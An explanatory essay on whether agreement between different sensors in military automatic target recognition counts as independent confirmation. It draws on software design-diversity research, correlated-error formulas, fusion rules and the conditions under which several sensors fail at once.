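# Multi-sensor fusion in automatic target recognition as a form of design diversity

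## Sensors, target recognition and design diversity

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as tank, launcher or truck. Armed forces increasingly supply it with combined data from cameras, infrared imagers, radars and radio receivers, an approach engineers call sensor fusion. They use it because fog or darkness that blinds one sensor may leave another working. Supporters often make the stronger claim that if two different kinds of sensor both report a launcher, each confirms the other, and a mistake is very unlikely.

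Reliability engineers have studied this kind of reasoning since the 1970s, mostly in software. They call it design diversity, which means using differently built components for one task in the hope that they will not fail on the same inputs. Their results are the natural starting point for judging fused sensors.

### From detection to a class

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical three-stage arrangement for recognising targets in radar images to Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, in 1993. A fast first pass discards the parts of a large scene that plainly hold no target and keeps a set of candidate regions. A slower second stage separates likely targets from natural clutter that resembles them. A classifier then extracts features, such as the pattern of strong reflections, and assigns a class, sometimes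 as specific as the model of aircraft, such as a Boeing 737 rather than an Airbus A330. Most writers now call the first two stages detection. An object discarded in the first pass never reaches the classifier.

Each kind of sensing, called a modality, produces quite different data. An electro-optical (EO) sensor is a camera that works in visible or near-visible light. It records shape and fine texture but depends on illumination. An infrared sensor records heat, so it works at night and shows a warm engine. However, Sami, Hasan and colleagues (2025) point out in *FDCT* that it loses a vehicle's surface texture.

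Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) transmits its own pulses and builds an image by combining the echoes it collects as its platform moves. Each pixel encodes the energy and timing of radar echoes, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), and the image can be noisy, coarse and geometrically distorted. However, SAR works in nearly all weather, day or night. A signals sensor is a receiver that identifies an object by its radio or radar emissions, so it has nothing to measure when the object is not emitting.

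### Three levels of fusion

Suppose a radar and an infrared imager both observe a vehicle parked at the edge of a wood. A system can combine their observations at the level of raw data, features or decisions, the three levels set out in *AI-Driven HSI* (2025), a review of hyperspectral imaging.

Data-level fusion overlays the radar and infrared images pixel by pixel, and a single classifier processes the combined image. Feature-level fusion first extracts features from each image, such as the spacing of the strongest radar reflections and the outline of the warm engine compartment, then combines them into one description and classifies it. Decision-level fusion uses a separate classifier for each sensor and a rule to combine their outputs. The radar classifier might label the target a launcher with some degree of confidence, while the infrared classifier gives the same label or a different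 one.

The level of fusion determines whether confirmations can be counted, because only decision-level fusion yields two classifications that can agree or conflict. The system of Sami and colleagues extracts features from visible and infrared images, joins them and passes the result to one classifier. Such a system may well be more accurate than either sensor alone, but it produces one classification from two measurements, so there is no separate infrared result to confirm that an object is a launcher.

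ATR can make two kinds of error. It can misidentify an object by assigning it to the wrong class, most importantly by classifying a civilian or friendly object as a target, or it can miss a real target by failing to detect or recognise it. The choice of fusion rule involves a trade-off between the two. If the system reports a target only when radar and infrared agree, misidentifications become rarer and misses more common. Accepting a detection from either sensor has the opposite effect. Claiming that fusion "reduces errors" therefore means little without specifying which kind.

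The cause of an error matters as much as its direction. Zhou and colleagues require a recognition system to withstand natural effects, such as the grainy noise of radar images or an obstacle in the line of sight, and, separately, deliberate interference. Testers can estimate how often natural effects occur by sampling enough scenes. They can't estimate the frequency of spoofing this way, because an opponent chooses when to deliberately produce false sensor data or false appearances so that a system misidentifies or misses an object. Even if two sensors' chance errors are independent, an opponent may still mislead both sensors together.

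### The Knight and Leveson experiment

A spare part protects a machine against wear, because two parts rarely wear out at the same time, but it doesn't protect against a mistake in the design. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, argued that copying software also copies its dormant faults, so each program in a redundant set needs separate authors. He traced the idea to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended that separate computers repeat a computation, preferably by different methods.

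Avizienis and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) turned this into a technique they named N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without contact with each other, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. The technique rested on what its inventors called a fundamental conjecture, that independently written versions would be unlikely to contain the same fault. Many engineers went further and assumed that the versions would fail independently in the statistical sense, so a handful of fairly good programs could form an extremely reliable system. Some even proposed testing safety software by running two versions on many cases and counting the output as correct wherever the two agreed, which is the same reasoning as treating agreement between sensors as confirmation.

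In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption statistically. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that made a targeting decision. Each version read simulated radar echoes, checked them against fifteen conditions, and decided whether the object was a threat that called for an interceptor missile. All the students worked from the same specification, which the experimenters had already cleared of ambiguities found in an earlier study, and were told not to discuss the work. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The experimenters drew a fresh set for every version so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. A version failed on an input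 if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference program.

Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives about 127 as the number expected if the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates. The observed number is about a hundred standard deviations higher. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed together.

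The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when the task required comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but not in arithmetic of limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer handled an angle of zero at the chosen point but forgot an angle of 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. Attending the same university did not explain the pattern either, since every common fault in their first analysis appeared at both universities.

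They later observed that many of the versions that failed together did so through faults with no visible relation to each other, sometimes in quite different parts of the program. The link was what a particular input required the programs to compute. By the same reasoning, two sensors without a shared weakness can both be wrong about the same vehicle if it is a hard case for each of them, even if the reasons differ.

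Even so, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, stress that majority systems of three versions drawn from the 27 were on average about ten times as reliable as a single version, although some of these triples were worse than some single programs. The average triple failed on roughly 40 inputs in a million, compared with about one if the versions had failed independently at their measured rates. Both comparisons are correct, but someone selling a redundant system will tend to quote the improvement over a single version, while someone certifying it will tend to quote the shortfall from independence.

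### The dispute with Avizienis's group

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming. Avizienis described the technique as a controlled process in which isolation rules block every channel through which one team's mistake might reach another, and a coordinating team answers all questions in writing. He wrote that Knight and Leveson had measured only a "casual programming process" and the work of classroom programmers. His group also considered the problem too small and the 200 acceptance tests too few. They cited their own flight-control experiment, which produced six versions in six languages. The teams in that experiment removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

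In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programmers had also worked in isolation, some of them 3,000 miles apart. Their specification was short because it left out how to solve the problem, which gives programmers more room to differ, whereas the flight-control specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms. All the university experiments had used students. Their most important point was that a voter compares outputs, so experiments need to test whether versions fail on the same input, and counting identical faults does not show this. The UCLA papers reported no test of independence. A NASA-led team that included Kelly had collected the data needed for such a test on 20 programs written under a process close to UCLA's, and it had also rejected independence.

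Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on the question of independence. They had concluded only that independence did not hold for their problem, and their critics had no data to show that it held for any other. The critics had a stronger case on the size of the effect. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, found that similar faults became rarer as the development process grew stricter. The 27 versions from 1986 had eight such faults, one of which appeared in four programs. The 12 versions of a later flight controller had two, neither of which appeared in more than two programs.

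Bishop also suspected that the interceptor problem was close to a worst case. Its specification joins many conditions with a logical OR, which hides an error in one condition whenever another condition is already true. Since all the versions read the same input, their hidden errors appear at the same time. Even so, the average triple in the NASA experiment failed only four times less often than a single version, and Bishop agreed that nobody can assume independence for design faults. Butler and Finelli took a stricter view in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs, experiments cannot justify assuming independence, and the informal arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

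The same pattern has since appeared in programs written by AI coding agents rather than students. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to agents built on 23 different models and obtained 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the 200 tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and it appeared across languages and vendors.

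Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst triple 419 times, because voting removed the errors peculiar to one program and left those that a majority shared. These figures make it hard to attribute the 1986 result to inexperienced programmers, but they do not settle the old argument over process, since models with overlapping training data may be less independent than the students were.

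### Different programs and different measurements

In all these experiments every version received the same input, whereas fused sensors receive different inputs, which is an advantage. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999), in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, use the term functional diversity for systems designed so that their components take different inputs. Their example is an industrial plant's protection system, in which one channel acts on temperature and the other on pressure. Aircraft designers follow the same principle when they fit instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical effects.

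Systems that use different sensors can be expected to fail more independently than a set of diverse programs. Programs that share an input all receive the same corrupted or awkward data, whereas a condition that spoils one physical measurement often leaves another untouched. Darkness, for example, deprives a camera of light but doesn't affect a radar echo. Zhou and colleagues remark that methods from ordinary computer vision do not always carry over to SAR without adaptation. A team working on radar images therefore also has to solve a somewhat different problem from a team working on photographs, and has less opportunity to make the same mistake. Bishop adds that several programs written to one faulty specification will all conform to it, and that functionally different systems offer some defence against this.

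The 1999 note shows that two channels which fail independently on each demand will still fail together more often than independence predicts if the demands that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other. In a real plant, temperature and pressure are related. Similarly, a radar and an infrared imager observe the same vehicle at the same moment, and a vehicle half hidden behind an obstacle is likely to be a hard case for both. Littlewood and his co-authors recommend functional diversity as good practice, but they conclude that the assessor must still measure how dependent the channels are, which seemed to them as difficult as measuring the whole system's reliability from scratch.

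### One error in many weapons

Autonomous weapons raise the question of shared errors across machines as well as within one. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a growing number of weapon systems, including drones, loitering munitions and air defences, use onboard computer vision for tasks such as target identification, though this alone does not make a weapon fully autonomous. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), a report by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, lists increases in the types of target that systems can engage, the number of systems that can operate together, and the tasks they can perform without a person.

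If one gunner mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the next may not, but a thousand munitions running the same software all have the same faults. When only one sensor's classifier is wrong, a second sensor in the same weapon may give a conflicting result, which gives the system or its operator some warning. When all the sensors share an error, their results do not conflict, and the error can recur in similar circumstances in every weapon that carries those sensors. Sending more of the same weapons adds no diversity. If a person must approve the strike, that person sees the sensors agree, which is when approval is easiest to give.

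Technical writing on ATR is often confident about the benefits of fusion. The abstract of the book chapter *Multisensor Fusion* says that fusion performs better than a single sensor type can and is robust to sensor failure, decoys, camouflage and jamming. Better average performance is easy to believe, and the voting results from software also support it. The stronger claim to be judged here is that agreement between sensors of different modalities on an object's class amounts to independent confirmation of that class.

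## Calculating what a second sensor adds

Suppose a radar classifier and an infrared classifier each get 1% of objects wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same object 1% of 1% of the time, or once in 10,000 objects. Independent confirmation would be so valuable because the error rates multiply. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020), a paper on self-driving cars, applies the same calculation to two sensing channels, either of which can operate the car alone. It concludes that if each channel fails with probability p, both fail with probability p², since the channels are independent. It puts the human crash probability at about 2 in 100,000. Squaring that gives 4 in 10 billion.

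If the sensors erred independently, they would also need much less testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 cases without a failure. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, derived the reduction for self-driving perception. By their formula, testers of two independent sensors need only show that each errs less than once in 100 cases, which takes about 370 error-free cases per sensor.

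Both benefits disappear if the errors tend to coincide. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), fusion algorithms often implicitly assume that each sensor's data degrade independently. This assumption is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera but leaves a radar's range measurements intact, and less so when a software fault delays the data before fusion.

### The joint failure formula

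Error correlation, written r, measures how much the errors of two sensors' classifiers fall on the same cases. It ranges from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning uncorrelated. Together with each sensor's error rate, r gives the probability that both sensors are wrong.

Score each sensor 1 when it is wrong about an object and 0 when it is right, and let both have the same error rate p. Each score then averages p. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both sensors are wrong, so its average is the joint failure probability. The covariance of the scores is that probability minus p². Each score has variance p(1 − p), and dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation:

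r = [P(both wrong) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

Rearranged, this becomes:

P(both wrong) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the result for independent sensors, and the second is what correlation adds. Dividing the whole by p gives the second sensor's error rate on just those objects that the first sensor got wrong, which is p + r(1 − p). With p at 1%, the approximate figures are:

| Error correlation r | Both sensors wrong | Second sensor's error rate when the first is wrong | At least one sensor wrong |
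|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 1.99% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2% | 1.98% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11% | 1.89% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 51% | 1.50% |
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint failures, and a correlation of 0.1, which would count as weak in most fields, multiplies them by eleven. In general, the second term exceeds the first once r is greater than roughly p, so for a given correlation, assuming independence underestimates joint failures by a larger factor as the sensors get better. If each sensor errs only once in 1,000 objects, the expected rate of joint failures is one in a million under independence and eleven in a million with a correlation of 0.01.

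For very good sensors the joint failure rate is close to r times p, so adding the second sensor cuts errors by a factor of at most about 1/r. Gottschalk and colleagues give the example of a correlation of 0.01, which limits the gain to a factor of 100, and remark that coefficients that low are "rarely found in nature". They trained pairs of simple neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and gave both networks in a pair the same image. The error correlation was about 0.71 when the two networks shared their training data and 0.58 when they didn't. To simulate different sensors in a simple way, the researchers then gave networks different views of three-dimensional digits. The correlation fell further, but not far enough to deliver the savings in testing. Two views of a digit have much more in common than a radar echo and a heat image, so these figures can't be used as estimates for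 military sensors, but they show that correlations far above 0.01 can arise without any obvious design flaw.

The formula counts every case in which both sensors are wrong, whether or not they make the same mistake. If the only possible answers are "target" and "not target", two wrong answers always agree. With more classes, the radar might classify a bus as a launcher while the infrared sensor classifies it as a tank, and the conflict would be visible. The joint failure rate is therefore an upper limit on the rate of false agreement. The confidence an agreement deserves also depends on how common launchers are among the objects observed, which a Bayesian combination of the evidence takes into account.

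### The AND rule and the OR rule

The two fusion rules introduced earlier are called AND (both sensors must report a target) and OR (either is enough). The table gives the error rates for each rule.

Suppose each of two sensors mistakes a bus for a launcher 1% of the time and misses a real launcher 1% of the time. The AND rule misidentifies the bus only when both sensors are wrong, but it misses the launcher when at least one is wrong. If the sensors' errors are uncorrelated, the rule cuts misidentification from 1% to 0.01% and raises misses from 1% to 1.99%. The OR rule misses the launcher only when both sensors are wrong and misidentifies the bus when at least one is, so under the same assumption it cuts misses to 0.01% and raises misidentification to 1.99%.

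Correlation between the sensors' errors reduces both the drop in misidentifications and the rise in misses that AND produces. At r = 0.5, AND lowers misidentification only to about 0.51%, with misses at 1.50%, and at r = 1 the second sensor changes nothing. If the thresholds stay the same, AND can never misidentify objects more often than either sensor does alone, however strong the correlation. The correlation can also differ between the two kinds of error. Two sensors might mistake the same buses for launchers but miss different launchers, so an assessor needs a separate correlation figure for each kind of error.

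This affects how far evidence from self-driving cars applies to target recognition. Gottschalk and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that reports a pedestrian if any one of its networks does. This OR rule suits a car because the error to avoid is a miss. Critics of a weapon usually worry more about misidentification, which the OR rule makes more common. So evidence that redundant sensors rarely overlook a pedestrian doesn't show that they rarely agree on a false target.

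Agreement between two sensors also means little unless their classifiers are designed to detect the same type of target. *Quantifying Performance Bias in Label Fusion* (Venzin, 2012), a thesis from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, considers pairs of systems designed to detect different types. Suppose a radar classifier is designed to detect launchers and an infrared classifier to detect tanks, and the fusion rule reduces their outputs to "target" or "not target". If both report a target, the AND rule reports one too. But no vehicle is both a launcher and a tank, so at least one classifier must be wrong. If the object is a launcher, the fused output still counts as correct.

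### Error curves for correlated recognition systems

A classifier reports a target when the evidence passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more targets but produces more false alarms. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which gives the proportion of targets found at each false alarm rate. They would like to calculate a fused system's curve from the curves of its parts, to avoid retesting every combination. Schubert (2005), in *Quantifying Correlation and Its Effects on System Performance in Classifier Fusion*, pointed out that engineers often don't measure the correlation between the parts, so the calculated curve may be inaccurate.

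Schubert, Thorsen and Oxley (2009), in *The effects of correlation on the performance of ATR systems*, use the covariance matrix of the systems to compute the correlation between each pair, then adjust the fused ROC curve for that dependence. Their formulas for the AND and OR rules give the exact curve rather than a bound. A companion paper, Schubert, Oxley and Bauer (2009), *Bounds on the ROC curves from fused correlated ATR systems*, gives bounds that help engineers choose which fusion rules to pursue.

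Venzin sets out the calculation as Schubert and her co-authors had developed it by 2005. It starts from how often each system reports a target, counting both correct reports and false alarms. The correlation determines how often both systems report a target at once. Subtracting the joint false alarms leaves the joint correct reports, which give the AND rule's success rate. For each false alarm rate, the method picks the pair of thresholds that finds the most targets.

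The correlation in these formulas is between the systems' reports, which is different from the correlation between their errors. Two good sensors report targets on mostly the same objects because both are usually right. Suppose half of all objects are targets, and each sensor detects 90% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of the rest. Even if their errors are independent, their reports have a correlation of 0.64. Using 0.64 in the joint failure formula would greatly overstate the risk.

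A more serious limitation is that the formulas in Venzin's thesis assume the two systems' false alarms on non-targets are independent, so the AND rule's false alarm rate is the product of the two separate rates. A critic of the weapon wants to know the rate at which both sensors mistake a bus for a launcher, and a curve calculated this way depends on an assumption about that rate. The formulas also hold the correlation constant at every threshold, and the curve is exact only if both assumptions are true.

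An error in the curve can also make the weapon's settings wrong. Suppose no more than 0.01% of civilian vehicles may pass the AND rule. A designer who assumes the sensors' errors are independent can let each sensor misidentify 1% of these vehicles, and can therefore lower both thresholds to recover some of the missed targets. If the error correlation is really 0.1, the fused system will misidentify 0.11% of civilian vehicles, eleven times the permitted rate.

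### Why errors coincide

A correlation coefficient measures how often errors coincide without explaining why. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) doubted that a single coefficient could capture the problem, because the chance of a shared failure varies from one input to the next. They replaced it with a function, θ(x), that later writers call the difficulty function. θ(x) is the proportion that would fail on input x, out of all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification.

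If two of these programs are picked independently at random, both fail on a particular input x with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the joint failure probability is the average of θ(x)², which equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. A variance is never negative, so under this model joint failures are never rarer than they would be if the programs failed independently. The two probabilities are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

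Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under a second, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The true probability is 0.26. Neither coin affects the other, but when one lands tails, the second condition is more likely to hold, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too.

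The effect is tiny for coins but large for rare failures. In another of their examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would cut failures by more than five orders of magnitude, but in the model it cuts them by about two. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, rather than the five that would be enough under independence. On an input that causes more than half of all programs to fail, adding programs to the vote makes it wrong more often.

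Littlewood and colleagues show that similar arithmetic applies to two particular systems when operating conditions replace single inputs. The joint failure rate is the product of the two systems' overall error rates, plus the covariance of their error rates across conditions, plus any covariance that remains within each condition.

A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 90% of scenes are easy, such as vehicles in the open, and each sensor errs in 0.2% of them. The other 10% are hard, such as vehicles half hidden by trees, and each sensor errs in 8% of those. Each sensor's overall error rate is then 0.98%, so if their errors were independent across all scenes, both would fail together in about 0.0096% of scenes. Suppose instead that the same scenes are hard for both sensors, and that their errors are independent only within each type of scene. They then fail together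 in 0.9 × 0.002² + 0.1 × 0.08² of all scenes, which is about 0.064%, or 6.7 times the independent figure.

Testing the sensors only on easy scenes, or only on hard ones, would show no correlation between their errors. The correlation appears when the scenes are mixed, because an error by one sensor means the scene is probably hard. Even then it is only about 0.056, which an assessor might easily dismiss.

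The second sensor is still well worth having, since joint failures are about fifteen times rarer than one sensor's errors. But more than 99% of joint failures happen in the hard 10% of scenes, so the joint failure rate depends heavily on where the system operates. If the share of hard scenes rises from 10% to 30%, that rate triples to about 0.19%.

Real systems may do worse than this, because errors may also coincide within each type of scene. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted their test images into eight bands by how uncertain the networks were, to see whether errors became independent among images of similar difficulty. The errors were still correlated in every band, with a correlation of at least 0.23.

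### Sensors with different hard scenes

Eckhardt and Lee's model uses one difficulty function for all programs, which is pessimistic for sensors that work on different physical principles. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure probability is the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of the two functions. A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

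The sensors in the invented case could instead have different hard scenes. The radar might do worse among metal structures, and the infrared imager over ground as warm as the vehicle. For each sensor, 10% of scenes are still hard, but no scene is hard for both. That leaves 80% of scenes easy for both sensors and 20% hard for exactly one. The joint failure rate is 0.8 × 0.002² + 0.2 × 0.08 × 0.002, or about 0.0035%. Each sensor is as accurate as before, but the pair now fails less often than the 0.0096% that independence predicts.

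Intermediate cases depend on how much the two sets of hard scenes overlap:

| Scenes hard for both sensors | Joint failure rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0035% | 0.37 times |
| 1% of all scenes | 0.0096% | the same |
| 5% of all scenes | 0.034% | 3.5 times |
| 10% of all scenes | 0.064% | 6.7 times |

Two diverse sensors can therefore fail together less often than independent sensors would, provided the covariance of their difficulty across scenes is negative. In this example, the joint failure rate equals the rate under independence when a tenth of the radar's hard scenes are also hard for the infrared imager. With any larger overlap, assuming independence underestimates how often both sensors fail.

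The second sensor's accuracy matters as well as its diversity. Littlewood and colleagues warn that adding a very different but much less reliable second program can produce a worse pair than using two programs written by the same good method. The invented case suggests how much accuracy might be worth giving up for diversity. If the radar is paired with a sensor that errs equally often in every type of scene, the joint failure rate is 0.98% of that sensor's error rate. Such a sensor could be wrong 6.6% of the time and still add as much as one that is wrong 0.98% of the time but struggles in the same scenes as the radar. Under the AND rule, though, the less accurate sensor might also miss many more real targets.

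There is little evidence on whether the covariance is positive or negative in practice. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, paired each Virginia program with each California program in the Knight and Leveson data. The average pair failed 30 times as often as independence predicts, but 1/64 as often as the average single program. These figures imply an error correlation slightly under 0.02.

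Popov and colleagues warn against applying either ratio to another system. If both sets of programs had been 100 times more reliable, the first ratio would predict a joint failure rate of about one in a billion, and the second would predict one in ten million. No theory shows which to use. The same objection applies to a supplier who measures the benefit of fusion in one trial and quotes it for a different pair of sensors.

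Littlewood and Miller found a positive covariance in the Knight and Leveson data too. They found a negative one in an experiment where researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call this case rather contrived, and in 2001 they saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Anyone who claims a negative covariance for a pair of sensors has to show which scenes are hard for each sensor and how few are hard for both.

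## Finding the errors that different sensors share

How often a radar and an infrared imager fail together depends on how many scenes are hard for both, and published trials of military sensors rarely report that number. Kim, Song and Kim (2018), in *Double Weight-Based SAR and Infrared Sensor Fusion for Automatic Ground Target Recognition*, found almost no published work on recognising targets with SAR and infrared together, which they attributed to security. There was also no public set of matching images, so they generated images of 16 ground targets with a commercial simulator. Without trial data, an assessor can still use physics to work out what each sensor measures, what degrades that measurement, and which of those conditions also degrade another sensor's measurement.

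### What each sensor measures and confuses

A camera needs a clear view of an object. Fog obstructs that view, and most of the loss in detection occurs before the fog becomes dense. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that an image-based drone detector found 91.9% of drones in clear air but only 38.2% in moderate fog. A trial that compares only clear air with dense fog would not show at what fog density detection fails. Even in good light, a camera can confuse objects with similar outlines, such as two trucks on the same chassis, one of which carries a launcher under a tarpaulin.

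An infrared imager works at night and can also cope with smoke and glare, according to *Admoab-DETR* (2026). Engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-warmed panels can stand out in infrared even when paint or vegetation hides the vehicle from a camera, as *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes. The imager does badly when an object and its surroundings reach the same temperature, a condition called thermal crossover.

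Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, measured the effect on thermal video of drones. Their detector missed 37.7% of drones without crossover and 65.3% with it. It missed 11.9% over water and 67.8% in urban areas. Among buildings, 11.1% of its detections were false, partly because it mistook aircraft for drones. These conditions overlap in the data, so the figures do not isolate any one cause. A truck is also larger and usually warmer than a small drone, so the direction of these effects is a better guide to ground targets than their magnitude. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists cloud edges and sea clutter as other sources of false detections.

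Some infrared imagers also record reflected light. Kim and his co-authors write that armed forces often use the mid-wave band (3 to 5 micrometres). Lenhard and colleagues point out that daytime mid-wave images contain substantial reflected sunlight, whereas long-wave images consist mostly of emitted heat. Sun glinting off a windscreen could therefore disturb a mid-wave imager and an ordinary camera at the same time. An assessor needs to know which band the system uses before treating "infrared" as a separate kind of evidence.

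A SAR image depends on the shape, material and orientation of the surfaces that reflect the radar pulses. Metal corners return strong echoes whether they are on a launcher or on farm machinery, and a small change in viewing angle can rearrange the bright points in a vehicle's image. Echoes that bounce off a wall on their way back can make an object appear where there is none. Kim and colleagues report that speckle, the grainy noise in SAR images, causes many false recognitions.

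A signals sensor compares the frequency, timing and modulation of a transmission with a library of known emitters. Darkness and paint don't affect it, but it can confuse platforms that carry the same transmitter. For example, a patrol boat and a fishing boat may use the same commercial navigation radar.

### Conditions that affect several sensors

The table rates how strongly each condition usually degrades recognition. The ratings are rough, because the effect depends on wavelength, distance and severity.

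| Condition | EO camera | Infrared imager | SAR | Signals sensor | Affected together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Strong | Slight | None | None | Mainly the camera |
| Fog | Strong | Some to strong | Slight | Slight | Camera and infrared |
| Heavy rain | Strong | Strong | Slight to some | Slight | Camera and infrared, sometimes radar |
| Occlusion | Strong | Strong | Some to strong | Some | All, the imaging sensors most |
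| Thermal crossover | None | Strong | None | None | Infrared only |
| Unfamiliar viewing angle | Some | Some | Strong | Slight | The three imaging sensors |
| Emission silence | None | None | None | Total | Signals sensor only |
| Built-up surroundings | Some | Strong | Strong | Some | All |

Rain affects infrared sensing by scattering the radiation and evening out the temperatures of wet surfaces. It can also weaken a radar signal, in the air and as a film of water on the antenna's cover. This affects car radars more than most SAR systems because car radars work at higher frequencies, typically 77 to 79 GHz.

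Occlusion is the most difficult source of shared error for a system that carries all its sensors on one aircraft. A camera and an infrared imager in the same turret have almost the same line of sight, so a wall that hides half a truck from one hides the same half from the other. Foliage may let some radar wavelengths through, but a solid building blocks the camera, the infrared imager and the radar.

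Putting the sensors on separate platforms reduces this problem but makes their images harder to match. In the scenario that Kim and colleagues describe, an aircraft takes the SAR image at a shallow angle while a drone or satellite takes the infrared image from above. The two images differ in angle and time, and a vehicle may have moved between them. The researchers assumed that the two images of each target had already been matched correctly, so their results don't account for matching errors.

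The last row is the hardest to measure. Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997), in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*, reviewed ten years of US Army research and reported that nobody had quantified clutter, meaning everything in a scene that doesn't interest the observer. Trained observers rated it low, medium or high. A scene that people rate as low in clutter from a photograph may still be full of strong radar reflections, so testers need a separate rating for each sensor.

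### The case for independent errors

The clearest argument for independence on physical grounds comes from self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed three sensing subsystems, each engineered separately on a different technology, which vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The authors, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, did not assume perfect independence. They assumed that any two subsystems make the same kind of error together at most c times as often as independence predicts:

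P(both wrong) ≤ c·p²

The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three subsystems are wrong. Three pairs are possible, so the probability of overlooking a real danger is at most 3cp². The same limit applies to reporting a danger that does not exist, called a ghost, so the probability of either error is at most 6cp². If c is small, showing that such errors occur less than once in a billion hours takes on the order of 100,000 hours of test data, rather than a billion.

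They expect c to be small for physical reasons. Bad weather affects a camera but not a radar, and irrelevant metal objects can confuse a radar but are unlikely to affect a camera. They say such pairs yield "completely non-correlated errors". They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. But they expect the errors to differ, because the camera would miss objects while the lidar would report false objects caused by particles in the air. The p² calculation quoted in the previous section, from *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), leaves out c.

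The joint failure formula from the previous section gives c = 1 + r(1 − p)/p, so c depends on both the error correlation r and the error rate p. If c is 1, each subsystem can err about 1.3 times in 100,000 hours and still meet the target of one error in a billion hours. At that error rate, a correlation of only 0.01 raises c to nearly 800.

The proposed testing would be unlikely to reveal this. In 100,000 hours, each subsystem would make about one error, and the testers would almost certainly see no joint error, even with that correlation. Data sufficient to estimate p therefore leave c almost unknown, so the claim of independence depends on the physical argument.

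That argument is incomplete because failures with different causes can still occur under the same conditions. Thermal crossover and poor light affect sensors differently, but crossover often occurs around sunrise and sunset, when the light is also poor. As the previous section showed, scenes that are hard for both sensors raise the joint failure rate. A city street can be hard for both radar and infrared because walls produce false radar echoes and buildings in the background make objects harder to find in infrared. Both effects are common in the same streets, although neither causes the other.

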